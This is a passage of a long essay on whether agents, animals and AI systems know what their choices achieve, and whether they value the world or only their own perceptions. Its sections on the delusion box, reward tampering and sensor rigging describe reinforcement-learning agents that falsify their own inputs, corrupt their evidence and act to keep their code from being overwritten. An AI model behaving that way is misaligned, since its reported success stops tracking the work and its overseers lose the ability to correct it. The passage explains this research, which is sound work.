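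With the original questions, they obtained the same statistically significant results as the 1997 experiment. The finding that players chose well before they had any hunch wasn't significant in either experiment. With the questionnaire, most players could identify one of the best decks every time the experimenters asked, beginning at card 20. They identified the best decks more reliably than they chose them. Leaving aside a few lucky early draws, only two players chose well without giving estimates that would justify the choice. One had been drawing at random for most of the game, and the other had explained in words what was wrong with the bad decks.

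These results remove the best-known evidence that players choose well before they know anything they can report, but they do not show that this knowledge produced the choices. Maia and McClelland point out that players may have worked out their estimates only when asked, by thinking back over the cards they had seen. The game also favours conscious reasoning, because players can take their time and the results appear as numbers. Maia and McClelland accept that in other tasks people can perform better than their descriptions of what they are doing would predict. They also cite Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people's explanations of their choices sometimes omit the factors that seem to govern those choices.

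In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied that their theory had never depended on whether players were conscious of the odds. They had argued that emotional signals help turn knowledge into good choices, and their main evidence came from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain. Several of these patients worked out which decks were bad but kept drawing from them, and they showed no skin response before doing so.

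Maia and McClelland instead suggest that the patients have trouble abandoning a choice that started well. They cite an experiment by Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah, who reordered the cards so that the $100 decks had no early advantage. Patients with this kind of damage then played as well as healthy people. Bechara and colleagues answer that abandoning a choice itself requires an emotional signal. On either explanation, the patients could give a correct account of the game without acting on it.

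### Better wheels without better theories

The card players each learned alone, but people often improve technology over generations by copying whatever worked and changing it slightly. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes an experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues reproduced this process with French university students. The students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by adjusting the position of a weight on each of its four spokes. They worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, then passed on the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student in the chain.

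Two things determine the wheel's speed. It spins up more easily if the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start if its centre of mass begins high and towards the front. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

| | First student in the chain | Fifth student in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last attempt | 123.6 metres per hour | 145.7 metres per hour |
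| Average score for understanding, out of 10 | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The greatest possible speed was about 154 metres per hour, so in four handovers the chains achieved roughly 70 per cent of the possible improvement on the first students' wheels, although the students' understanding didn't improve.

In another 14 chains, the students could also write down a theory for the next person. Their wheels improved at about the same rate as those in the other chains, and their understanding hardly changed. Most of the useful theories covered only one of the two factors. Students who inherited a theory about how weight was distributed around the axle mostly built balanced wheels, and did better on questions about that factor but worse on questions about the centre of mass. Those who inherited a theory about the centre of mass did better on questions about it but worse on questions about weight distribution.

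Like an inherited liking for honey, the information each student received reflected what had worked without the reason. But the students didn't make changes blindly. Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not on the team, told Scientific American that imperfect understanding is still some understanding, and that the students avoided changes that would have made both the start and the top speed worse. Each student also knew one specific consequence, the speed of the arrangement they had inherited, but lacked the more general knowledge needed to predict how an unfamiliar wheel would run.

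### When competence requires a model

The fifth student needed little understanding because the task never changed. An agent that has to achieve many different goals needs more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can recover a predictive model of its environment from its behaviour. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of the probability that each action leads from one state to another, like the 0.7 in the example of the two paths. Others use the term for different things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes.

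They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it has at least two possible actions, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent sees the full current state and chooses actions by a fixed rule based on its goal and history. A goal may have several parts, such as reaching the ridge, then the stream, then the camp. The number of parts is the goal's depth. For every goal up to a maximum depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. They assume nothing about how the agent works inside or whether its preferences satisfy the axioms of decision theory.

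The proof uses goals that offer a choice between two incompatible tasks. Suppose we ask a forager to take the left path 100 times, and let it commit at the start to reaching the valley either more than *k* times or at most *k* times. A competent forager will choose whichever is more likely. If it switches when *k* is about 70, we can infer that the path leads to the valley about 70 per cent of the time. Stauffer and colleagues inferred their monkeys' utilities in a similar way, but here we know the goal and use the choice to find a probability.

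If P is the true probability, the error in the recovered estimate is at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the left path, P is 0.7. If the forager fails at 10 per cent of goals with up to 11 parts, the estimate could be wrong by as much as 0.22. For goals with up to 101 parts, the error is at most 0.07. The behaviour of an agent that achieves longer goals must therefore reflect its surroundings more accurately. The formula still allows large relative errors for rare events, so a competent agent may have learned almost nothing about them.

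Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its behaviour. A model becomes unavoidable only when an agent has to get through a sequence of steps.

They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formula did not guarantee that the estimates would be accurate. Still, the recovered probabilities were close to the true ones on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. The proof covers only agents that see everything relevant, which real animals and robots do not. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents with incomplete information and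 shows that simpler goals are enough.

The result goes further than the usual "as if" theorems. Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility given some set of beliefs, which need not be true. The method of Richens and colleagues recovers the actual probabilities, and an agent's behaviour can reflect these only if learning, inheritance or a designer supplied them.

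Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, or anything deeper about what it knows. This distinction matters because the proof relies on a fairly small set of goals. A forager could inherit a fixed answer to each of the 100 questions about the left path, and we would recover the figure of 0.7 from its reflexes. Fixed answers are a less plausible explanation of broader competence. In an environment with 20 states, there are about ten trillion sequences of ten states to visit, and no animal or computer could learn a separate response to each by trial and error.

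The method can recover an agent's model only if we already know the agent's goal, so it can't identify the goal of an unfamiliar agent. A forager told to reach the valley will show us how the paths work whether it cares about the valley, about obeying, or about the feeling of having obeyed.

### What language models say about themselves

Researchers can ask a language model to describe its own choices, as Maia and McClelland asked their players. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples in which the riskier option was always the right answer. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although the examples contained no such description. Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, reports that models trained to give particular weights to different features of the options could accurately report those weights. Further training in self-description made the reports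 more accurate, including reports about decisions for which the models hadn't been trained to use particular weights.

A model might predict its own behaviour by guessing from what it has read about similar models. *Looking Inward* (2024) provides some evidence against this explanation. Models trained to predict their own behaviour did so more accurately than other models trained on the same data about that behaviour. When the researchers changed how a model behaved, its predictions about itself changed too.

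A model that accurately reports what it chooses may still misreport how it reaches an answer. Anthropic's researchers examined the internal workings of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found one pathway that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit exactly. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. It had presumably learned to add and to explain addition from different features of its training data, and nothing had forced its explanation to match its method.

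The reported weights are more like the card players' estimates. They are accurate and would be enough to justify the choices, but a model could infer them from what it would choose in various cases. The report would then be true even though it played no part in the original decision.

### Knowing and acting as if

An agent knows what a choice achieves if it would choose differently, without further trials, once it learned that the choice no longer leads to that result or that the result is no longer worth having. Adams and Dickinson's rats knew in this sense that the lever produced a particular food. Rats that press out of habit only act as if they knew it, and so does a forager that returns to a camp because it has done well there on average. Even when both kinds of agent are equally successful, the difference matters in practice, because an agent that only acts as if it knew will continue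 after the reason for the choice has gone.

Passing one test may reflect knowledge of a single connection. Success with many new goals is better evidence of a general model of how actions lead to results, because it is hard to explain without one. The ability to give an explanation is weaker evidence than either. The rats couldn't give one, the patients gave a correct one and still lost money, and Claude 3.5 Haiku added correctly but gave a wrong explanation of how it did so.

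An agent can know one result of its choice and only act as if it knew another. A forager that plans a route to a honey tree knows that the path leads to honey, but it may not know that honey also improves its chances of having surviving children. With respect to fitness, even a forager that plans can resemble the rat that presses from habit, because it would keep planning excellent routes to honey if honey stopped contributing to reproduction.

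Such a forager can't be choosing honey for the sake of its descendants. It can foresee both the honey and the taste, so it could be aiming at either, and the devaluation test doesn't distinguish between them. A rat that presses less after tasting the sucrose again may have wanted a pleasant taste, or it may have wanted the sucrose itself and learned from the taste that it had gone bad.

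## The argument that an agent can value only its own states

A forager that plans a route to a honey tree can foresee both the honey and its taste, and so far only its choices in unusual situations could tell us which of them it wants. One argument would make such tests unnecessary, because it concludes that no agent can want anything except its own future states. De Blanc states this argument in order to refute it. Step by step, it goes like this:

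1. Once we know the complete state of a forager's mind, knowing more about the outside world doesn't help us predict its decision. (The mind "screens off" the world from the decision.)
2. Whatever the forager's utility function takes as its input must therefore be in its mind.
3. The input must therefore be a state of its mind and not a state of the world.
4. When it compares outcomes, it can therefore judge only between the experiences it anticipates.

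If an agent could value only its own states, people who willingly die to save others would have to expect more satisfaction in their last moments than in the rest of their lives if they survived.

The claim about screening off is true. If the bees abandon their hive overnight, a forager that hasn't heard about it sets off just as it would if the hive were full. The forager can also calculate only with information in its head, but its predictions can be about things outside its head. It pictures several possible futures, and each picture includes its own later mind along with honey, children and everything else it can imagine. De Blanc says the mistake is to confuse the mind doing the calculating with the future minds in these pictures. The forager can base its utilities on any part of a picture.

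The argument would also rule out valuing one's own future states. In the morning, a forager has to predict both the honey it will eat that evening and the sweet taste, because neither is present in its mind yet. If it couldn't value the honey for that reason, it couldn't value the taste either.

De Blanc also doubts that anyone could feel a lifetime's satisfaction in a few moments, but cites no evidence. Robson and Samuelson's model suggests the same, because it puts an upper limit on utility. With that limit, forty more years at a tenth of the maximum pleasure would contain about two million times as much pleasure as one final minute at the maximum. A commenter on the post offers egoists a better explanation of self-sacrifice. People who let others die may feel guilty for the rest of their lives, so they might sacrifice themselves to avoid decades of pain. This could be true of some people,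 but it is a claim about their psychology, and the argument was supposed to settle the matter by logic.

### The stamp collector

The AI researcher Nate Soares makes a similar point with a parable. Some philosophers find a robot that always chooses whichever option will leave it with the most stamps, so they call it a stamp collector. Then they learn that the robot is controlled by a program that tracks its inventory only through a few sensors. They decide that the robot can't be pursuing stamps, which are outside its head, and must be trying to increase the value of a stamp counter in its memory.

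But the program has no more direct access to the counter than to the stamps. Both are physical things that it can affect only by acting. The counter also doesn't explain how the robot chooses, because "it picks the highest counter" needs as much explanation as "it picks the most stamps". A real explanation would describe the steps. For example, the program might use its sensors to build a model of the world, predict how many stamps each action would put in the inventory, and take the action with the highest prediction.

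Someone could also build a robot that predicts the value of its counter and takes the action that raises it most. Soares thinks this hypothesis is more complicated but possible, and proposes testing it by offering the robot either one stamp, or no stamps and ten added to its counter.

| | One stamp | Ten added to the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Change in stamps | 1 | 0 |
| Change in the counter | 1 | 10 |

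In the parable, the robot takes the stamp even when the alternative is an astronomically large increase in its counter, or the highest value the counter can hold. The philosophers reply that refusing the increase must raise some other quantity in its head, and they invent a new quantity whenever they need one. Their theory now fits anything the robot might do, so it cannot predict what the robot will do, like the function U that gave 1 to whatever the forager did.

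Soares decides what the robot does, so the story isn't evidence about real creatures. It does show that the two designs differ and that an observer can tell them apart if the robot understands the offer.

### The two pills

A commenter on de Blanc's post describes a comparable test for people. Your best friend is dying, and you can use only one of two pills. If your friend swallows pill A, he will recover, but you will believe for the rest of your life that he died, and you will never meet him again. If you swallow pill B, he will die, but you will always believe that he recovered and now lives on another planet, and you will occasionally hallucinate a pleasant conversation with him.

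The pills separate a friend's health from the belief that he is healthy, as the sweetener and the tasteless capsule separated sweetness from sugar. The commenter assumes that you would choose pill A and concludes that you want your friend to be healthy, not just to believe he is. A wish to avoid lasting guilt can't explain this choice, because pill B would remove the guilt. An egoist would have to say that the few minutes of shame before B took effect would be worse than a lifetime of grief after A.

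One reply is that a hallucination you couldn't distinguish from your friend might be as much a person as he is. We can avoid this complication by leaving the conversations out of the example.

A more serious weakness is that the choice is hypothetical. Another commenter asks whether you would kill someone for $100 if you would then forget it and could never find out. Someone with a perception-determined utility function would probably say yes, but hardly anyone does. However, people lose nothing by refusing an imaginary offer, refusing makes a good impression, and they may not trust the person who promises to erase the consequences. One participant expected many acquaintances to accept if offered $100,000. These cases show what it would mean to value something beyond one's own experience, but only real choices can show how many people do.

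### Two rules for choosing

The disagreement is easier to resolve if we write down how each kind of agent chooses. Let *h* be the agent's history, meaning everything it has perceived and done so far, and let *a* be an act it could take now. An agent with a world-state utility function U considers each way the world might turn out, w′, and follows this rule:

choose *a* to maximise Σ P(w′ | h, a) U(w′)

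An agent with a utility function *u* over its own history considers each longer history it might go on to have, h′, which includes *h* and *a*:

choose *a* to maximise Σ P(h′ | h, a) u(h′)

P(w′ | h, a) is the probability of w′ given the history and the act, and Σ means adding up the results for all the possibilities. Both rules use only the history up to the moment of choice, so screening off is compatible with either.

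Tim Tyler, commenting on de Blanc's post, had a different reason for favouring histories. He notes that an agent has to reconstruct the world from its perceptions, and concludes that the world-state functions it can calculate are a subset of the perception-determined ones. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) make a related point about artificial agents in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent's beliefs can't contain more information than the history they summarise, so a reward based on the history can capture any task that a reward based on beliefs can.

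Tyler is right about the mathematics, as long as the function takes the agent's acts as input as well as its perceptions. For any world-state function U, we can define the utility of a history as the expected value of U given that history:

u(h′) = Σ P(w′ | h′) U(w′)

If we put this into the rule for histories, we get:

Σ P(h′ | h, a) u(h′) = Σ P(h′ | h, a) Σ P(w′ | h′) U(w′) = Σ P(w′ | h, a) U(w′)

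The last step uses the law of total expectation. If we take the average for each possible history and then average those results, weighted by the probability of each history, we get the overall average. Each act therefore gets the same score under both rules, so the rules always lead to the same choice.

For example, suppose a forager leaves its child at camp and cares only whether the child eats that day, so U is 1 if the child eats and 0 if not. If the forager gathers food and sends it back with a relative, the child eats with probability 0.8. In the evening, a child that has eaten runs out to greet the forager with probability 0.75, and a hungry child never does.

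The world-state rule gives gathering food a score of 0.8. Under the history rule, the forager will see a greeting with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A greeting proves that the child has eaten, so it has a utility of 1. The forager will see no greeting with probability 0.4. In half of those cases the child has eaten anyway, so the utility is 0.5. The score is (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8, the same as under the world-state rule.

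This *u* is a function of the forager's own history, but it gives the greeting a high score only because the greeting is evidence of a meal. A history in which the forager sends the food and then dies before evening scores 0.8, even though the forager will never see the child again. Tyler's observation therefore shows that a function of perceptions and acts can describe the choices of an agent that values something else, not that agents value their perceptions.

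### When an act corrupts the evidence

Suppose the forager could instead spend the day eating a mushroom that would make it see the child running to greet it, whatever had really happened. The forager would send no food, and the child would have only a 0.3 chance of eating. The table compares four ways of scoring the two acts. In the last row, the mushroom also replaces the forager's memory of eating it with a false memory of gathering food.

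| What the forager scores | Gather food | Eat the mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the child eats | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Its full history, including its acts | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| What it sees: 1 for a greeting, 0.5 for none | 0.8 | 1 |
| What it will remember, taken at face value | 0.8 | 1 |

The full history includes eating the mushroom, so the forager knows that a greeting afterwards is no evidence of a meal, and the history rule still agrees with the world-state rule. The forager that scores only what it sees applies utilities that were correct for an ordinary evening to a situation where they are wrong.

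A false memory causes the same problem even if the forager takes its acts into account, because the law of total expectation requires the later history to include the act, and a false memory leaves it out. General suspicion of its memories may not solve the problem. Suppose the forager knows that half of the days it remembers as gathering days were really mushroom days. A remembered greeting then scores only about 0.56, but the mushroom guarantees one, while gathering food scores (0.6 × 0.56) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.54, so the forager still chooses the mushroom. A forager that follows the world-state rule avoids this mistake because it scores the child's chances using what it knows when it chooses. Its later beliefs matter only if it will need them to look after the child.

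Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can change it. They show that, in some environments, such an agent can be optimal only if it sometimes acts at random.

An observer who watches the forager's choices therefore can't distinguish U from the matching function of the forager's full history. The observer can distinguish either one from a liking for the greeting itself only if the forager can get the greeting without the meal.

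### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) analyse this temptation in idealised artificial agents. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal learning agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can produce, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. The reward is a number included in each observation. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers use it to study the limits of what an agent could achieve.

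Ring and Orseau add a "delusion box", which stands for anything that lets an agent alter its own inputs. On each step, the agent acts on the world and writes a program for the box. The world's output passes through this program before the agent observes it. They compare four agents that differ only in what they value and how they weight the future.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Uses the box? |
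|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it observes | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, they calculate a probability above which it will try to use the box. Let *p* be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. The highest possible reward is 1. If the agent tries to use the box, it expects a reward of at least *p*. If it doesn't, it expects at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), which assumes that a world without a box would always give it the full reward. It will therefore try to use the box by the time *p* exceeds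 1/(2 − *r*). An agent with an average reward of 0.5 will do so by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and one with an average reward of 0.9 by the time it is 91 per cent sure.

Ring and Orseau present most of their results as arguments rather than full proofs. They assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident about the box, and that the outside world can't detect the box's program and so can't punish the agent for using it. At first they also assume that the agent can't die. When they let the environment overwrite the agent's code, they find that the best reinforcement-learning agent, under some further conditions, behaves exactly like an agent that wants only to keep its code unchanged, because it has to survive to keep receiving its false rewards. An agent that values only its own inputs may therefore still work hard to control the world.

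The three agents that use the box do so because of the utilities Ring and Orseau gave them, so the result doesn't show that every intelligent agent would. Avoiding the box doesn't prove that an agent values the world, either, since it could reject a pleasant illusion out of curiosity. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it can learn little from observations that it programmed itself, but its utility also depends only on its history.

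A utility function over histories can also take account of what happens after the agent's death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions, which still assign values to histories of acts and perceptions. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a limited stretch of history, which researchers sometimes interpret as a chance of death. The designer then has to decide how much a history that ends is worth. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent can take a reward of 1 safely or try for a reward of 2, with a 50 per cent chance each time that everything ends first. If each step counts half as much as the one before, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. This calculation assigns no value to anything after the end, but a forager that cares about its child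 could assign a high value to a history that ends just after it has sent the food.

### Utility from a learned model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes a way to design agents that don't use the delusion box. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions. It then averages the utilities of the possible sequences of states in the model, weighting each by its probability. This is the same construction that turned U into a function of the forager's full history. Hibbard got the idea from introspection. Hibbard, whose dogs were out of sight, believed they were resting in the kitchen and was satisfied that they were reasonably happy. Someone who wants the dogs to be well has a reason to avoid any delusion that would hide their condition.

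In one of Hibbard's examples, a switch resets randomly to on or off every fourth step and otherwise stays as it is. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its act matches the switch's next position. It normally observes the switch, but it can replace this observation with anything it likes. If it keeps watching, it will be right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average utility of 0.875. If it replaces its observations, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone.

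Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, accepts the premise that an agent has no direct access to its environment. Ideally, the agent's utility would depend directly on the state of the world, but a learned model of the world is the best available substitute. So accepting the premise doesn't commit anyone to the view that agents value only their experiences.

Hibbard's paper gives two examples rather than a general proof, and in both the agent needs good observations to earn its utility. If the world were perfectly predictable, an agent that had learned how it works would gain nothing by continuing to watch, so it would have no reason either to avoid the box or to seek it. The designer also has to describe what the agent should value before knowing what its model will look like. An instruction such as "keep John Smith healthy" works only if the agent learns to recognise John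 Smith and his health. Mistakes in the model can also be dangerous. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

Everitt and colleagues identify another problem with rewards that depend on an agent's beliefs. The agent's model might represent 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that always interprets the numbers the same way would then encourage the opposite behaviour, though nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresaw this might try to prevent changes to its model.

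Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, define the two kinds of agent for a single choice. With P for the agent's beliefs, their definitions are:

value of an act to a reward agent = Σ P(s | a) P(r | s) r

value of an act to a utility agent = Σ P(s | a) u(s)

Here *s* is the state of the world that results from the act, and *r* is the reward the agent then observes. Their example is a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose it would win 60 per cent of its games and lose the rest, but could instead resign and alter its sensors to report a win. The reward agent expects 0.2 from playing and 1 from altering its sensors, so it alters them. The utility agent expects 0.2 from playing and −1 from resigning, so it plays.

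Everitt and Hutter prove that a utility agent has no incentive to alter its sensors if its utility doesn't depend on their state. The condition is necessary because the sensors are part of the world, so a utility function over states of the world can depend on them. For example, it could give the highest utility to any state in which the sensors report a win. An agent that maximises this function will delude itself just as the reward agent does. An agent can therefore have a "state-based" utility and still care about nothing outside itself.

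They also show that an agent can corrupt its evidence about what is valuable. Suppose the chess program is unsure whether it should win or lose. It believes there is a 2/3 probability that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 probability that losing is worth 1, while a neutral result is worth 0 either way. Losing has an expected value of −1/3, so the program should prefer the neutral result. But if it loses and rigs its sensors to report a reward of 1, it will later have evidence that losing is good. If it evaluates its acts by what it will believe afterwards, it will value losing at 1.

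Their solution is to allow only acts for which the rewards the agent expects to observe match the rewards its beliefs about value predict. They prove that the agent's later beliefs about value will then, on average, equal its present ones, as the law of total expectation requires. For example, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change how likely you think it is to contain milk, though seeing milk there should. In a simulation with 20 possible states, a reward agent always chose a state with a false maximum reward, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only undeluded states. The proof covers only a single choice, and the designer still has to provide suitable initial beliefs about what might be valuable.

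### An egoist about to be copied

An agent that cares only about its own perceptions is possible, but it may not want to remain one. Wei Dai (2011), in *Where do selfish values come from?*, uses ideas from AI design to describe three ways an agent could be selfish. It could have a utility function determined by its perceptions, as AIXI does. It could have a fixed utility function over world states that includes a detailed description of the agent itself. Or it could start out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

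In the comments, Dai gives an example that poses a problem for the perception-determined egoist. The egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Suppose the egoist thinks it is equally likely to become either copy. Before the copying, it expects 0.5 units if the chooser takes the one unit and 1 unit if the chooser gives the other copy two, so it wants the chooser to give. After the copying, the chooser will feel only its own pleasure, so it will take the one unit. The egoist can foresee this and would prefer to become a different kind of agent before it is copied.

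An agent with a fixed description of itself might avoid the conflict, because the description could fit both copies. Dai doesn't think humans started out this way, since nobody is born with a detailed self-description in the brain. A commenter replies that a brain could point to whatever body it is in, as a memory address refers to whatever a given computer has stored there. This would explain how people can care about themselves as things in the world. But after copying, the same pointer would refer to a different body in each copy, so the conflict would return.

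Dai still considers it plausible that humans are perception-determined egoists, that their concern narrows with each observation, or that they used to be like this and have since changed themselves into agents with fixed selfish values. The copying case is compatible with all three possibilities. It shows that an egoist would have a reason to rewrite its own values if it could do so and could foresee being copied. No human ancestor was ever in that position, so selection could have produced such egoists without their instability ever putting them at a disadvantage.

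## What an evolved desire is about

Natural selection could have produced a forager that cares only about its own perceptions, or one that cares about honey or its children. Philosophers have looked for evidence in the history of inherited desires. Some try to explain what a mental state is about by what earlier states of the same kind did for the animals that had them. Others ask which desires would have made ancestors better parents.

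### The frog and the pellet

A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving that passes in front of it. This is usually an insect, but the frog will also snap at a pellet that someone rolls past. Whether the frog has then made a mistake depends on what the signal in its brain means. If the signal means "food", it was wrong about the pellet, but if it means "something small, dark and moving", it was accurate and the frog was just unlucky that the object wasn't food.

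If a signal meant whatever causes it, this one would partly mean pellets, and no signal could ever be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories that base meaning on biological function instead. On the usual account, an organ's function is whatever it did in ancestors that led selection to favour it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestors survive, so pumping is the function. A diseased heart still has this function even if it can't pump. In the same way, a signal can have the function of standing for food and still occur when there is none.

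The thumping is easy to exclude because it was a side effect, but often a whole chain of effects mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gene that changed the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope's blood then took up more oxygen, so the animal could graze on higher ground, where richer summer pasture made it healthier and more likely to reproduce. Every link helps to explain why the gene spread. The frog's detector likewise responded to something small, dark and moving, which led to a catch, then a meal, then more frogs. The forager's liking for honey is part of a similar chain, from the taste and the sugar to nourishment and children. A theory of content has to pick out one link in each chain as the thing the signal or desire is about.

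### Which link the signal is about

Ruth Millikan works out what a signal means by looking at the system that uses it, which she calls the signal's consumer. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau illustrates the idea with monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake because each response helps the listener survive when that predator is near. In the frog, the consumer is the system that catches prey. It fed ancestral frogs only when there was food where the tongue landed, so for Millikan the signal means frog food and is mistaken when the pellet triggers it.

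Karen Neander works out what the signal means from the system that produces it. Selection can favour a sensitivity only if some ancestors had it, and no frog's eyes ever responded to nutritional value. They responded to size, darkness and movement, so she takes the signal to mean something small, dark and moving. On this view the frog is right about the pellet, but it can still make mistakes. For example, a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

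In Papineau's own theory, the content of a desire is the effect for which selection favoured it, and beliefs get their content from the desires they serve. If someone goes to the fridge because they want food, the belief behind the trip is that there is food in the fridge, because the trip will satisfy the desire only if there is.

According to Nicholas Shea's theory, as Carruthers (2023) explains it in *On Valence*, a signal's content is the part of the information it carries that explains why it has kept its role. Spurrett adopts this theory partly because it doesn't require a clearly separate consumer (a system that uses the signal), which is hard to find in a real brain, and partly because it allows processes other than natural selection to stabilise the role.

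None of these philosophers was writing about foragers and honey, but their theories can be extended to the case.

| Theory | What settles the content | The forager's response to honey |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | The condition under which the response helped ancestors | The taste means nourishing food |
| Neander | What the sense organ evolved to respond to | The taste means sugar |
| Papineau | The effect for which selection favoured the desire | The desire is for sugar, nourishment or children, depending on which effect counts |
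| Shea | The information that explains why the signal kept its role | The taste means nourishment if selection alone fixed the liking, but perhaps something else if learning did |

Neander's theory covers only the senses, so it applies to the desire for honey only if that desire takes its content from the forager's perception of honey. The theory also leaves it unclear whether taste misrepresents a sweetener. It does so only if the taste receptors' function is to respond to sugar rather than to any molecule of a suitable shape.

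All four theories explain what the taste signals, so none of them makes the taste itself the content. A forager that can represent its own sensations could still want them, and a theory of what the tongue's signals mean doesn't settle whether it does.

In an early version of a theory based on function, Fred Dretske considered ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets guide them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their death. We can then say either that the internal magnets misrepresented the location of the sediment or that they correctly indicated the local magnetic field, and their function fits both descriptions. Dretske suggested that a state is about the more distant thing if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect it. A forager can find honey by the sound of bees, by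 smell or from a friend's directions, and no fixed list of cues covers all the possibilities. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the creature dies. A further difficulty is that all the forager's cues lead to the same taste as well as to the same honey.

*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* cites more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to solve the problem of the frog and reports a consensus that none of their solutions is convincing.

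### The kimu

Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu to show a problem with theories like Millikan's. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red triggers. These kimu enjoy it, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers avoid them.

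Pietroski thinks the kimu want to see red and may know nothing about snorf. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. On Millikan's theory, however, the brain state means that no snorf are nearby, because only their absence made the climb useful. Millikan accepts this result, and Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than looking at flowers. On Neander's theory, the brain state means red.

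Millikan's answer can mislead us about what a forager with a sweet tooth will do when sweetness no longer indicates nourishment, just as "they want to avoid snorf" would lead us to expect the kimu to stay away from the flag. The flag case doesn't show whether the kimu want red things or the sight of red. To test that, we could give them red-tinted glasses, make sure they understood how the glasses worked, and see whether they still climbed.

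### A desire that raised fitness need not aim at it

An obvious objection to Papineau's theory is that a person may not want the result that led selection to favour their desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants sex but not babies, even though babies may be the reason selection favoured the desire. The theory also has trouble explaining new desires. The encyclopedia's example is someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree wearing two carrots for horns. Probably nobody has wanted this before, so the desire has no history of selection that could give it content. Papineau can reply that new desires combine concepts from older ones, but then he has to explain why only some desires get their content this way.

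A desire's content has to help explain what a forager does with the desire, whereas the history of selection explains why the forager has it. If the content were the last effect in the chain, every inherited desire, including thirst, fear of bears and the liking for honey, would be a desire for descendants. The content then couldn't help explain why a thirsty forager goes to the stream and a hungry one to the honey tree. Spurrett notes that organisms pursue goals such as getting enough calories or avoiding tigers, but generally don't represent them as goals.

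The same gap appears when the effect is pleasure. Suppose honey tastes good because ancestors who enjoyed it ate more of it. This implies that enjoying honey was useful, but not that foragers eat it for the enjoyment. To infer what an agent wants from what selection favoured, we also need a premise about how the desire works.

### Parents who care and parents who want relief

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson tried to supply such a premise in *Unto Others* (1998). Their argument concerns ultimate desires, which an agent has for their own sake. An agent has an instrumental desire because it believes that satisfying that desire will help satisfy another. Psychological hedonism holds that only pleasure and pain move us, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* classifies it as an empirical thesis. If it is true, a parent can want her child to recover, but only as a means to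 her own comfort. A psychological altruist has at least one ultimate desire for someone else's well-being.

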